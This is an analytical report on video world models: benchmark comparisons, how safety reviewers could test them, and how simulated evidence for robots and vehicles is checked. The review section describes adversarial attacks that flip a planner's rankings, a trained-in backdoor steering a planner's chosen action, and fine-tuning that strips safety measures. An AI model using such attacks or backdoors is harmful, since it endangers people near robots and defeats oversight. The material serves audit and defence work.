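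The three models averaged 73.3, 73.8 and 71.2 before this multiplication, so the gap comes almost entirely from characters that disappear, jump or suddenly change size. Only five of the twelve models supported third-person view.

Session length matters most for memory. The average first-person memory score fell from 65 in sessions of up to 15 seconds to 41 in sessions of 30 to 60 seconds. LingBot-World 2.0's score fell from about 72 to 35, and Genie 3's from 80 to 62. But NVIDIA's SANA-WM scored 61 in the longer sessions, almost the same as Genie 3 and well above Happy Oyster's 41. Few open models therefore score well on memory in longer sessions, but Google is not the only company with a model that does.

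WorldRoamBench also reports more modest progress for Ant than Ant does. Between the first and second versions, LingBot-World's first-person memory score rose from 44 to 53 and its physics score from 31 to 44. Its scores for commands and picture quality hardly changed, and the second version's pictures lost at least as much visual appeal within a minute as the first version's did. That loss is a reason not to take "drift-free" literally, though it doesn't disprove the claim about the hour-long session.

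### WBench gives open models a better result

Ying and colleagues published WBench in May 2026, before LingBot-World 2.0. It has 289 cases with an average of 3.7 instructions each, and 22 separate measures. The team tested 20 models, including ordinary video generators that continue a clip from its last frame. All 20 took part in the 158 cases about moving through a scene:

| | Genie 3 (closed) | Happy Oyster (closed) | LingBot-World 1 | HY-World 1.5 |
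|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 73.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Video quality | 75.2 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| Match to the described scene | 72.5 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Consistency | 82.6 | 84.3 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| Physics | 65.7 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 |

On both WBench and WorldRoamBench, open models do at least as well as closed ones on navigation and picture quality, but the physics results conflict. LingBot-World 1, an open model, scored more than five points higher on physics than the closed Genie 3 on WBench, but more than 35 points lower on WorldRoamBench.

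WorldRoamBench steers the user into walls, while WBench's navigation cases mostly check whether the video looks physically plausible. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between WBench's physics score and video quality across the 20 models, so the physics score may largely reflect video quality. WorldRoamBench is therefore the better guide to whether a wall will stop the user.

LingBot-World's high consistency score is also partly due to low motion, since a scene is easier to keep consistent when little moves. When Ying and colleagues lowered the scores of videos that barely moved, LingBot-World's score for returning to the same view fell from 92.7 to 67.1, while Genie 3's fell only from 79.9 to 78.4. HY-World 1.5 still scored 84.9, so an open model kept the lead on this measure, but LingBot-World fell behind Genie 3.

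Closed video generators did much better than open ones when the instructions described events or actions in words. Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 85.6 for carrying out a character's actions, while the best open generator scored 55.6. WBench did not test Genie 3 or Happy Oyster on these instructions, so it can't show whether closed interactive models have the same advantage.

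To check WBench's automated scores, 400 people compared pairs of videos. Their rankings closely matched WBench's, with correlations of at least 0.94 on all ten aspects tested, but each ranking covered only four to six models. The results support using WBench to rank models whose scores clearly differ, but not to decide between two models a point apart.

### How fair are these comparisons?

Open models had one advantage, because the testers could control how they ran. Xu and colleagues could use Genie 3 and Happy Oyster only through the models' websites. A script pressed the keys, downloaded the finished video and cut off the loading screen, and a person checked where the response to the first command began. Network delays could still have affected the timing, and Google could have changed Genie 3 between sessions without telling the testers.

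Other choices put some open models at a disadvantage. Yume 1.5, from Shanghai AI Lab, takes text instructions, so the testers summarised every 32 frames of key presses as one sentence. The summary could omit a brief turn, and Yume would then lose points for not turning.

Several of WorldRoamBench's authors also had an interest in the results, because they work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster and the Qwen model that judged it. Nothing in the results suggests that they favoured Happy Oyster, which came third in first-person view, behind a Google model and an NVIDIA one. But its first place in third-person view would be more convincing if an independent team reproduced it. Other evidence is scarce. Of the seven benchmarks that Xu and colleagues compare, only theirs and WBench included closed models.

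The results are also getting old. Google has since released Genie 4, so the closed models' lead may have grown. Open developers have released new models too. *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) lists Matrix-Game 3.5 and Echo-WM among the current systems. *LongWM-Bench* (November 2026) is a newer benchmark for long sessions.

### What several suppliers now offer

The benchmark results and developers' own reports suggest that some abilities are now widely available, while others still come from only one or two companies:

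| Ability | Who offers it |
|---|---|
| Steering accurately through a scene in first-person view | Ant, NVIDIA, Skywork and Tencent with open weights; Alibaba as a closed product |
| Good picture quality for up to a minute | Most of the developers tested |
| Changing the scene with typed instructions | Ant and Tencent with open weights; Google and Alibaba as closed products, with no common test of quality |
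| Remembering a place after 30 to 60 seconds | Google, and NVIDIA with open weights |
| Keeping control of a visible character | Alibaba and Google |
| Stopping the user at solid objects in first-person view | Google, and Alibaba less reliably |

First-person navigation is close to becoming a commodity, although its suppliers are less independent than the list suggests. Ant built its free model, LingBot-World, from Wan2.2, which Alibaba had released earlier.

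Google and Alibaba have their clearest lead in simulating solid objects, which matters more for testing a robot than picture quality does. But even Genie 3 failed more than a third of the first-person mechanics tests, so a robot maker could not rely on it to show which movements would cause a collision. Neither benchmark measures how accurately a model predicts the force or movement of a particular robot arm. In its report on the first LingBot-World, Robbyant says the model still has difficulty with tasks such as picking up a specific cup from a cluttered table.

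## What would a safety reviewer test, and what access does each test need?

A safety reviewer would look for five kinds of failure in a world model: harmful or infringing content, physical predictions that are wrong but look right, plans that exploit the model's errors, tampering, and private recordings that reappear in the output. Anyone with an account can test a product's content and some of its physics. Reviewers usually need the weights to test planners or search for tampering. To learn why a model fails, they often need the training data as well.

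### Content that appears during play

In January 2026 Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, used Project Genie, the public version of Genie 3, to make playable imitations of Nintendo games. Kotaku reported that these included Super Mario 64 and the Zelda game Breath of the Wild. Peters was surprised when the hero of the Zelda imitation opened a paraglider. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) quotes his guess that the model had learned this from videos of people jumping and gliding in the real game. Shortly before Peters's article was published, Project Genie stopped generating Mario worlds. The stated reason was the "interests of third-party content providers". According to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*, other users posted worlds in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto.

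A filter on the opening description can catch the word "Mario", but it can't catch a paraglider that appears because of the player's actions. If a player can press one of eight keys each second, a one-minute session from the same opening can unfold in 8⁶⁰ (about 10⁵⁴) ways. A reviewer therefore has to play, or write a script that plays, and check the video throughout.

Tests of ordinary video generators suggest that a lot of harmful content could get past safeguards. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests generators that take a picture as well as a text description, as Genie 4 can, because the combination can produce harm that a text-only test would miss. It reports unsafety scores of up to 44.5, where higher is worse. But these generators produce finished clips rather than sessions that a user steers.

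*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models. It adds that existing benchmarks cover a narrow range of content, such as crime, hate and privacy violations. A robot maker would also want to know whether a model generates footage of unsafe handling, because a policy might learn from it.

### Predictions that look right

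In WorldRoamBench, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 had the highest first-person scores of all twelve models for reflections and shadows (69.1) and for keeping a scene's shape steady as the camera moved (80.7). But it scored only 4.8 for mechanics, which includes what happens when the user walks into a wall. Someone watching a Lyra video would have little reason to suspect this weakness until the user hit one.

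These errors become dangerous when a robot acts on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle its camera can't see. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and the robot may react too late to stop.

The same survey distinguishes the information a model needs for a task from the information it needs for safety. The cup-pushing arm's model could correctly predict where a push will move a cup even if it discarded whether the cup is glass or plastic, a difference that matters only if the cup falls.

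A reviewer can find many physical errors from outside by comparing a model's predictions with recordings or simulations of the same events. Finding out what information a latent model has discarded usually requires access to the model's weights.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner can make a model's rare errors common because it chooses the action sequences that the model scores highest. Suppose a model badly overrates one sequence in 1,000 (an invented figure). Tests on ordinary recordings would seldom reveal this, but a planner that samples 9,000 sequences at random will find about nine overrated ones and favor them. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the search concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data.

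Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in released latent models. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a model, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a cat. The team tested a model called DINO-WM on 148 problems that each involved getting through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30 to guide the next round. After every round, the team ran the current plan in a simulator.

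| Rounds of planning | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Between rounds 11 and 30, the plans kept improving by the model's estimate of how close they would get, but their real results got worse. The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point in the 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved, and in the other six it lost at most 8%.

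The team found no reliable warning sign in the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on the door task, and a measure of how far the predicted ending lay from the training data scored 0.47. This makes sense because the planner had selected every plan for looking successful.

A small extra network did help. It reads the predicted states and estimates the total movement that would connect them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement:

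total cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took hardly any longer. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead proposes training the world model further on the situations the planner leads it into.

Tian and colleagues also traced the bad plans on the door task to training data in which some recorded positions did not match the video frames. A model trained further on corrected data reached 82%. They could find the mismatch because the developers had released the data along with the weights.

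### Tampering with the model or its inputs

In the first section's invented example, the planner scored a low push at 0.2 and a push at the rim at 0.9, and chose the low push. If an attacker altered the camera image so that the scores became 0.5 and 0.4, the planner would choose the push at the rim. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) calls this a trajectory-ranking attack and cites the TRAP experiment as early direct evidence of one. A reviewer who checks only the accuracy of the predicted frames could miss the attack, because the attacker needs to change only how the plans rank.

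An attacker can also hide such a preference in the weights as a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes one for *LeWorldModel*. The attacker trains the model so that the planner's top-ranked plan begins with an action close to one the attacker has picked. The victim's code, goal and test data are clean, and the manipulation persists through the planner's repeated rounds of sampling.

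*Towards Safe World Models* lists attacks at every stage of a system, from the training data to the updates a robot makes after acting. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes security testing in this area as just beginning and the published figures as preliminary. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often it would work on a commercial robot.

### Private recordings

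The best-known evidence on private data comes from image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues generated many pictures from the same caption and looked for almost identical results. They recovered near-copies of training images, including photographs of individual people.

A world model trained on footage of homes or streets could have the same problem. Peters's paraglider suggests that Genie 3 learned something common to many videos rather than copying one of them, so it isn't an example of this problem.

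A reviewer could give a model the first frame of a recording and compare the video it generates with what really happened next. This test requires a copy of the recording. To tell whether a realistic kitchen that appears in a session is someone's actual home, a reviewer needs the training data.

### Matching tests to access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. Black-box access is what a product's users have. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal information. White-box access lets a reviewer inspect the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code and documents, and the results of the developer's own tests.

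| Test | Least access that allows it | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Play many sessions and look for harmful or infringing content | Black-box access to the real product | Weights show what the model generates without filters; data shows whether a copied work was in the training set |
| Compare predictions with known physical outcomes | Black-box | Weights allow exact repeats with one change |
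| Check whether a planner exploits errors | Black-box in principle, but each plan takes thousands of predictions | Weights make the number practical; data may reveal the cause |
| Search for altered images that mislead the model | Black-box, slowly | Weights make the search much faster and stronger |
| Look for a backdoor in the model | White-box for a serious search | Data and training records may show how it got there |
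| Find out whether a latent model has discarded safety information | White-box | Data shows whether the information was there to learn |
| Look for private recordings in the output | Black-box, with a copy of the recording | The full dataset lets a reviewer search for matches |

The test in the third row is possible in principle but would be hard to run in practice through a company's product. The planner in the door experiment needed 300 × 30 = 9,000 predictions for each plan, or about 1.3 million for all 148 problems. Few companies would let an outsider run that many.

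### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Genie 4 refuses to generate a scene, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to produce it or a filter blocked it.

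Suppose an auditor attacks the model by looking for the smallest change to the arm's camera image that would make the push at the rim score best. The auditor would use the gradient, which gives the effect of every number in the image on the score. An auditor who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient in roughly the time of a few predictions. Without them, the simplest method is to change one number at a time and query the model again. A 720p colour image contains 1,280 × 720 × 3 numbers, so a single gradient would take about 2.8 million queries. More sophisticated methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe them as inefficient ways of estimating what white-box access provides directly.

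White-box access can also provide evidence that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to those politics.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* has critics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box access creates fewer risks for the developer than stronger access does, that the same test works on models of any design, and that the results describe how the system would really behave. It leaves open when auditors need more access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI law, claiming that there would always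 be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because access can be necessary but not sufficient. The case for black-box tests is strongest when a product contains more than the model. Genie 4, for example, runs with a Gemini model that plans events and with filters that block content, so a reviewer with only Genie's weights would not be testing the product subscribers use.

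The door experiment supports both sides. Tian and colleagues discovered the failures by carrying out the plans, without looking inside the model. But they used the model's internal states and its training data to explain and repair those failures.

### Thirty thousand sessions

Suppose a reviewer plays n sessions of a product and sees no failure. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

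(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a product fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, the reviewer needs 30,000 sessions without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of play. The standard isn't extreme, since a service with a million sessions a day could meet it and still have nearly 100 failures daily.

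A reviewer can use scripts to play the sessions. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced developer access on 19 November. Each session can last only about a minute, and Google DeepMind charges about $6.05 per minute of video, so 30,000 sessions would total about 500 hours and cost about $181,500. The highest of the three listed tiers allows ten sessions at once and 1,000 requests a day. Even if each session counts as one request, the test would take 30 days on that tier and 600 days on the lowest, which allows 50 requests a day.

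Limits vary between companies. World Labs lets each user start about six worlds a minute, according to its developer guide, *Rate limits*. At that pace, a reviewer could start 30,000 worlds in three and a half days.

With open weights, the reviewer can run as many sessions in parallel as there are chips to rent. LingBot-World 2.0 generated 1.75 frames per second on the single chip that Xu and colleagues used, and its video plays at 16 frames per second. The 1,000 hours of video, at two minutes a session, would therefore take about 9,100 hours of computing, which 100 such chips could finish in four days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $18,000. The model is too slow for live play on that chip, but tests with scripted key presses don't need to run at live speed.

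A reviewer with the weights can also save a session just before something goes wrong and try a different action from that point. Genie 4's users can't do this after a session ends, because Google DeepMind provides no way to reopen it.

Thirty thousand sessions is a minimum. One failure in 30,000 sessions would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300, and the reviewer would need roughly 47,000 sessions in total, with no other failures, to get it back below 1 in 10,000. If the software that checks the videos misses half the failures, the reviewer would need 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000. If the company updates the model halfway through, the earlier results apply to a version that has been replaced.

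The result also applies only to sessions like those tested. Someone who wants harmful output will choose inputs likely to produce it rather than press keys at random, so a low failure rate in ordinary play is weak evidence that a determined user would fail too. To test that, reviewers need the kind of directed search that Casper and colleagues describe.

### What researchers have found inside open models

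Meta's V-JEPA models produce no images for anyone to check. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that this is by design. Researchers have instead used the downloadable weights to study what the models represent.

One method borrows from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. Researchers show the model two similar videos, for example one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears, and one in which it vanishes. They measure the model's "surprise" as the gap between the state it predicted and the state it encodes from the real frame:

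surprise = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖₁

The model passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score about 50%. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), V-JEPA averaged 85.7% on the IntPhys benchmark's tests of object permanence. Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the impossible event happened out of sight.

These scores don't show a general grasp of physics. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) compares models on three such benchmarks. A V-JEPA 2 model trained by the paper's own team scored 96.9% on IntPhys, but only 53.0% on GRASP and 57.4% on InfLevel. A larger version scored lower on IntPhys (88.5%) and higher on GRASP (65.1%). A reviewer who ran only IntPhys would have greatly overestimated the smaller model's grasp of physics.

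Another method looks for one physical quantity at a time. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read the quantity from the model's internal numbers:

ŷ = w · z + b

Here z is the internal state, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of a quantity such as a cup's speed. Researchers fit w and b to examples whose true speed they know. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites CALIPER, a project that used video encoders to recover outcomes that depend on mass and friction.

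Probe results are easy to misread. A probe may fail to find the weight of a cup because the video doesn't show whether the cup is full. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* therefore compares each probe's result with how well the quantity can be recovered from the same observations. It also compares the result with the model's own forecasts, because a model may hold information that its predictions don't use.

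Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on work by Joseph and colleagues, who used probes to study how an open video encoder, VideoMAE, represents the direction of motion. The newer paper intervenes on the encoder's internal state while it runs. In its simplest form, such an intervention adds a multiple of a chosen direction v:

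z′ = z + αv

If v stands for leftward motion and the model's output changes accordingly, the model was using that information. But VideoMAE isn't a world model in the strict sense, because it doesn't predict the effects of actions. Someone would have to repeat the work on a model that controls a robot before reviewers could learn much from it about the robot's safety.

For the cup-pushing arm, a reviewer could train probes to distinguish glass cups from plastic ones. If even powerful probes failed on clear pictures, the planner probably couldn't account for the difference. That would be a useful warning that successful pushes wouldn't provide, however many there were.

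### Does a finding about open weights apply to the product?

A company that builds a robot on an open model will usually post-train it first, so the robot runs a somewhat different model from the one outsiders examined. Whether a finding still applies depends largely on which part of the model the company changed. DINO-WM plans with the output of DINOv2, an image encoder whose weights stayed fixed while DINO-WM was trained. Meta also left V-JEPA 2's encoder unchanged when it trained the version for robots. If an encoder discards the difference between glass and plastic, every product that uses it unchanged will have the same flaw, though retraining the encoder may fix it.

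Further training can remove a flaw, as it did when corrected data raised success on the door task to 82%. Flaws also vary with the task and the planner. With the same planner, DINO-WM lost 52% of the problems it had solved on the door task and none on two other tasks. JEPA-WM, another released model, lost 14% on the door task with one planner and 32% with another.

Reassuring findings are the least likely to hold once a company trains a model further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures. A world model that refuses to generate violence might stop refusing after a company trains it on the company's own footage, even if no one intended this.

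Attacks seem to carry over more easily. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on the closed language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models. The backdoor in *When the World Lies* also works through a planner that the victim sets up with clean code, so a company that downloads an unofficial copy of the weights can't rely on its own clean software for protection.

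A reviewer who finds a failure in the open weights can test the product for it, which takes far fewer trials than a blind search. If the open model makes a wrong prediction in one of every 20 trials with glass cups, and the product fails at the same rate, 59 trials have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. If all 59 succeed, the reviewer has good evidence that the company reduced the problem. With Cosmos 3, the reviewer could also run NVIDIA's public post-training script for a robot arm and check whether the failure remains.

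### Between full release and none

Companies can give reviewers more than a customer gets without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

A company can run the reviewer's code on its own servers and return only the results. The reviewer can then calculate gradients, train probes or fine-tune the model without getting a copy of it. The company still has to check what leaves the server, since some internal measurements would let someone reconstruct the weights. In a variation, the company gives the reviewer a mock model and mock data to develop tests on, then runs the finished tests on the real ones. This would suit the planner test, because a script can run all 1.3 million predictions without a person watching.

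Reviewers can also work at the company's offices, on machines they can't take data away from. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work is expensive, but it may be the most realistic way to let outsiders search private footage from homes or vehicle fleets.

In finance, contracted auditors already see confidential records under nondisclosure agreements, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. An AI developer can hire auditors on similar terms, but where no law sets the rules, the developer chooses the auditors and decides what they may publish. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Without those details, readers can't tell whether an audit was a thorough inspection or a few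 hours of prompting.

Researcher programmes have usually offered less access. Those that Casper and colleagues found in early 2024, such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, gave outsiders black-box access and limited documents. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind gave a small group of researchers and creators early access to Genie 3, expecting this to help identify risks before a wider release. With staged access, the company can still fix a problem or delay the launch, but the public learns little unless the testers can publish their findings.

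People who test a public product without an invitation face a legal problem. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* prohibits users from "knowingly generating harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content". Testing the filters means trying to generate such content, so a researcher could lose their account during a test.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. A company could make both promises without showing anyone its weights or data, though it would need a way to tell researchers from people who only claim to be testing. The promises would make black-box tests safer to carry out, but a reviewer would still need separate permission to look for a backdoor or search the training footage.

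## Who can check a private simulator that supplies safety evidence?

When a company tests a vehicle or robot inside its own world model, outsiders can check the results only if the company allows it or a regulator requires it. In the European Union, the authority that approves driverless vehicles can examine the company's account of its simulator and run physical tests, but the public sees little of this evidence.

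To test a vehicle's driving policy, engineers run it through thousands of simulated scenes and count the collisions. The count can then serve as evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company owns the policy and the simulator, and usually chooses the scenes too.

### Waymo and Wayve

Waymo, a robotaxi company that shares a parent company with Google, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. Waymo (2026) says the company started from Genie 3, whose weights Google DeepMind keeps private, and post-trained that model to generate both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

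Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but some dangers are too rare for even a large fleet to record. Waymo's world model can generate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also move other road users, change the weather with a typed instruction, or replay a recorded drive along a different route, for example to test whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. Waymo says such simulations create "a more rigorous safety benchmark". Its announcement includes many sample videos but no figures for how often simulated drives ended the same way as real ones.

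The rare scenes for which simulation is most useful are also the hardest to check, because nobody has a recording of a real drive through a tornado to compare with the simulated one. Replays have a similar problem, because a recording shows what other drivers did when the Waymo car gave way, but not what they would have done if it had kept going. Waymo probably couldn't stage a tornado on a test track, but it could stage some of the other scenes.

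A company can also go wrong by training and testing a policy in the same world model. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, gives the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in this model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well when the company tests it there. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that supports the company's driving software, its simulator and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. An error about wet roads in that shared model could affect all three. Waymo's real-world miles are an important check on such errors, but they come from software versions that have already been on the road, so a new version needs new evidence.

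Wayve, a British company, develops driving software and a family of world models called GAIA. GAIA-2, from March 2025, generates video for several camera views at once. *GAIA-2* (2025), the technical report, says engineers can steer the video with internal data from a proprietary driving model. An outsider would not have that data.

Wayve built the next version, GAIA-3, specifically for evaluation. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). It can create dangerous variants of a scene, or show the scene as a different vehicle's cameras would see it. Wayve says early studies found that simulated tests closely mirror real driving, but James gives no figures for how closely they match. Wayve also says it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. This is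 hard to interpret without the starting rate, which could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

Wayve is also working with Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project. Zenzic, a British organisation that supports self-driving projects, says the partners will develop a framework for judging how faithful a simulator is in different driving conditions. The university's involvement is useful, but one of the project's stated aims is to demonstrate that simulation tools are credible. The results would be more convincing if the partners also published the conditions in which GAIA-3 failed.

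### Google DeepMind's comparison with real robots

Google DeepMind has published much more about a simulator for robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Veo, the company's video generator, can predict how well robot policies will perform. The researchers post-trained Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate views from four cameras, given a starting image and a series of robot poses.

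The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. It tested them on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

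The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates also rose and fell with the real ones, but they were too low. To measure ranking errors, the team used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrongᵢⱼ

n is the number of policies, and Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate. wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the most serious ranking mistake for each policy and averages these mistakes across all policies. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking.

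A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still get their success rates wrong. In a hypothetical example, three policies succeed in 90%, 70% and 50% of real trials, but a simulator predicts 60%, 40% and 20%. The MMRV is 0 and the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. A developer could rely on this simulator to choose between the policies, but a regulator could not rely on it to decide whether to approve one, because that decision depends on how often the policy fails.

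Choromanski and colleagues also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, none of which the policies had seen in training. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted which changes would lower performance most, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. These scores are good but cover only a handful of conditions. Every policy did badly when the robot had to handle a new object, so there was little difference between policies for the simulator to predict.

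In the most direct safety test, the team looked for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, then running the strongest policy in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This shows that a simulator can reveal dangers without putting anyone at risk, but not how many it missed. To find that out, the team would also have had to recreate scenes that looked safe in simulation.

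An outsider could repeat the method but not the exact experiment. The paper does not mention any release of the post-trained Veo model, the robot recordings or the policies. A university with the same type of robot, ALOHA 2, could set up similar tasks, use the published formulas and substitute an open world model such as Cosmos 3. This would test whether the approach works with that model, but it could not confirm Google's results. Choromanski and colleagues report some weaknesses, including trouble with small objects and a video in which an object appears from nowhere.

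### How a matching total can mislead

Suppose a policy fails in 2% of real scenes. The simulator reproduces 60% of those failures and invents failures in 1% of the scenes that are really safe. The failure rate it reports is:

0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218, or 2.18%

This is very close to the true 2%, but the simulator has missed 40% of the real failures. With 10,000 scenes, the results look like this:

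| | Real failure | Real success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| Simulated success | 80 | 9,702 | 9,782 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The totals of 218 and 200 nearly match because the 98 invented failures roughly cancel out the 80 missed ones. A reviewer who sees only the totals cannot discover this.

The error becomes more serious when the company uses the simulator to improve the policy. Suppose engineers fix all 218 simulated failures without causing new ones. The company could then honestly report a perfect score in simulation, but the vehicle would still be unsafe because the policy fails in the 80 scenes that the simulator got wrong, or one scene in every 125.

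Checking a simulator once is also not enough, because the simulated failure rate may match the real one for one version of a policy but not for the next. If the new version fails in only 0.5% of real scenes and the simulator's error rates stay the same, the simulated failure rate will be 1.3%, more than twice the true rate.

A reviewer needs paired results from running each scene both in reality and in the simulator and recording whether the outcomes agree. If chance affects the outcome, the reviewer should repeat each scene several times, because even two real attempts can end differently. Choromanski and colleagues ran the same 80 combinations both ways, so they had the data for this comparison. They published overall success rates and correlations, but not how many failures occurred in both, only in reality, or only in the simulator.

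Paired testing takes many real trials when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, 1,000 real scenes would produce about 20 failures. If the simulator reproduced 12 of them, its estimated reproduction rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. To narrow the margin to roughly 10 points either way, the reviewer would need about 92 real failures, from about 4,600 scenes. That is feasible for a robot arm that drops cups, but serious car crashes are too rare. A reviewer would have to use milder events, such as hard braking, which a simulator may reproduce better than crashes.

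### What the EU requires of simulated evidence

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer can use simulation as part of its evidence if it shows that the simulator is credible. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls for a "simulation handbook" covering the simulator's management, the staff's expertise, the simulator's limits, its data and its accuracy. Several of the requirements would be particularly useful for checking a world model. The manufacturer has to:

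- store every version of the simulator that it used to produce evidence, and trace results to the right version;
- list the scenarios it used to check the simulator, and their limits;
- justify the difference between simulated and real results that it treats as acceptable;
- measure how much random variation affects the results, and be able to repeat a run exactly;
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary;
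- explain why it trusts any parts that came from another organisation.

Generative world models start from random noise. To repeat a run, a car maker would need the same version of the model and a record of the noise or the number that produced it. A car maker that rented a model through an API might be unable to repeat its tests after the supplier updated the model. Open weights, or a contract that kept the old version available, would avoid this problem.

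The regulation leaves the manufacturer to propose a maximum difference between simulated and real results, and the authority assesses the justification. This is sensible because a test of parking needs different accuracy from a test of emergency braking. But the regulation allows statistical comparisons between two sets of results, and the simulator in the 2.18% example might pass one. It also suggests measures that suit a paired comparison, such as the vehicle's position over time and the moment it starts to brake. An authority that wants to find missed failures should insist on comparing these measures scene by scene.

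Some of the requirements fit conventional simulators better than learned ones. For example, the manufacturer has to change the simulator's parameters slightly to find out which matter most. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can change the number that represents tyre friction. A world model has billions of weights, and none of them represents friction alone. The engineer could vary the amount of rain in the scene instead, but would be relying on the model to simulate rain's effect on the tyres correctly.

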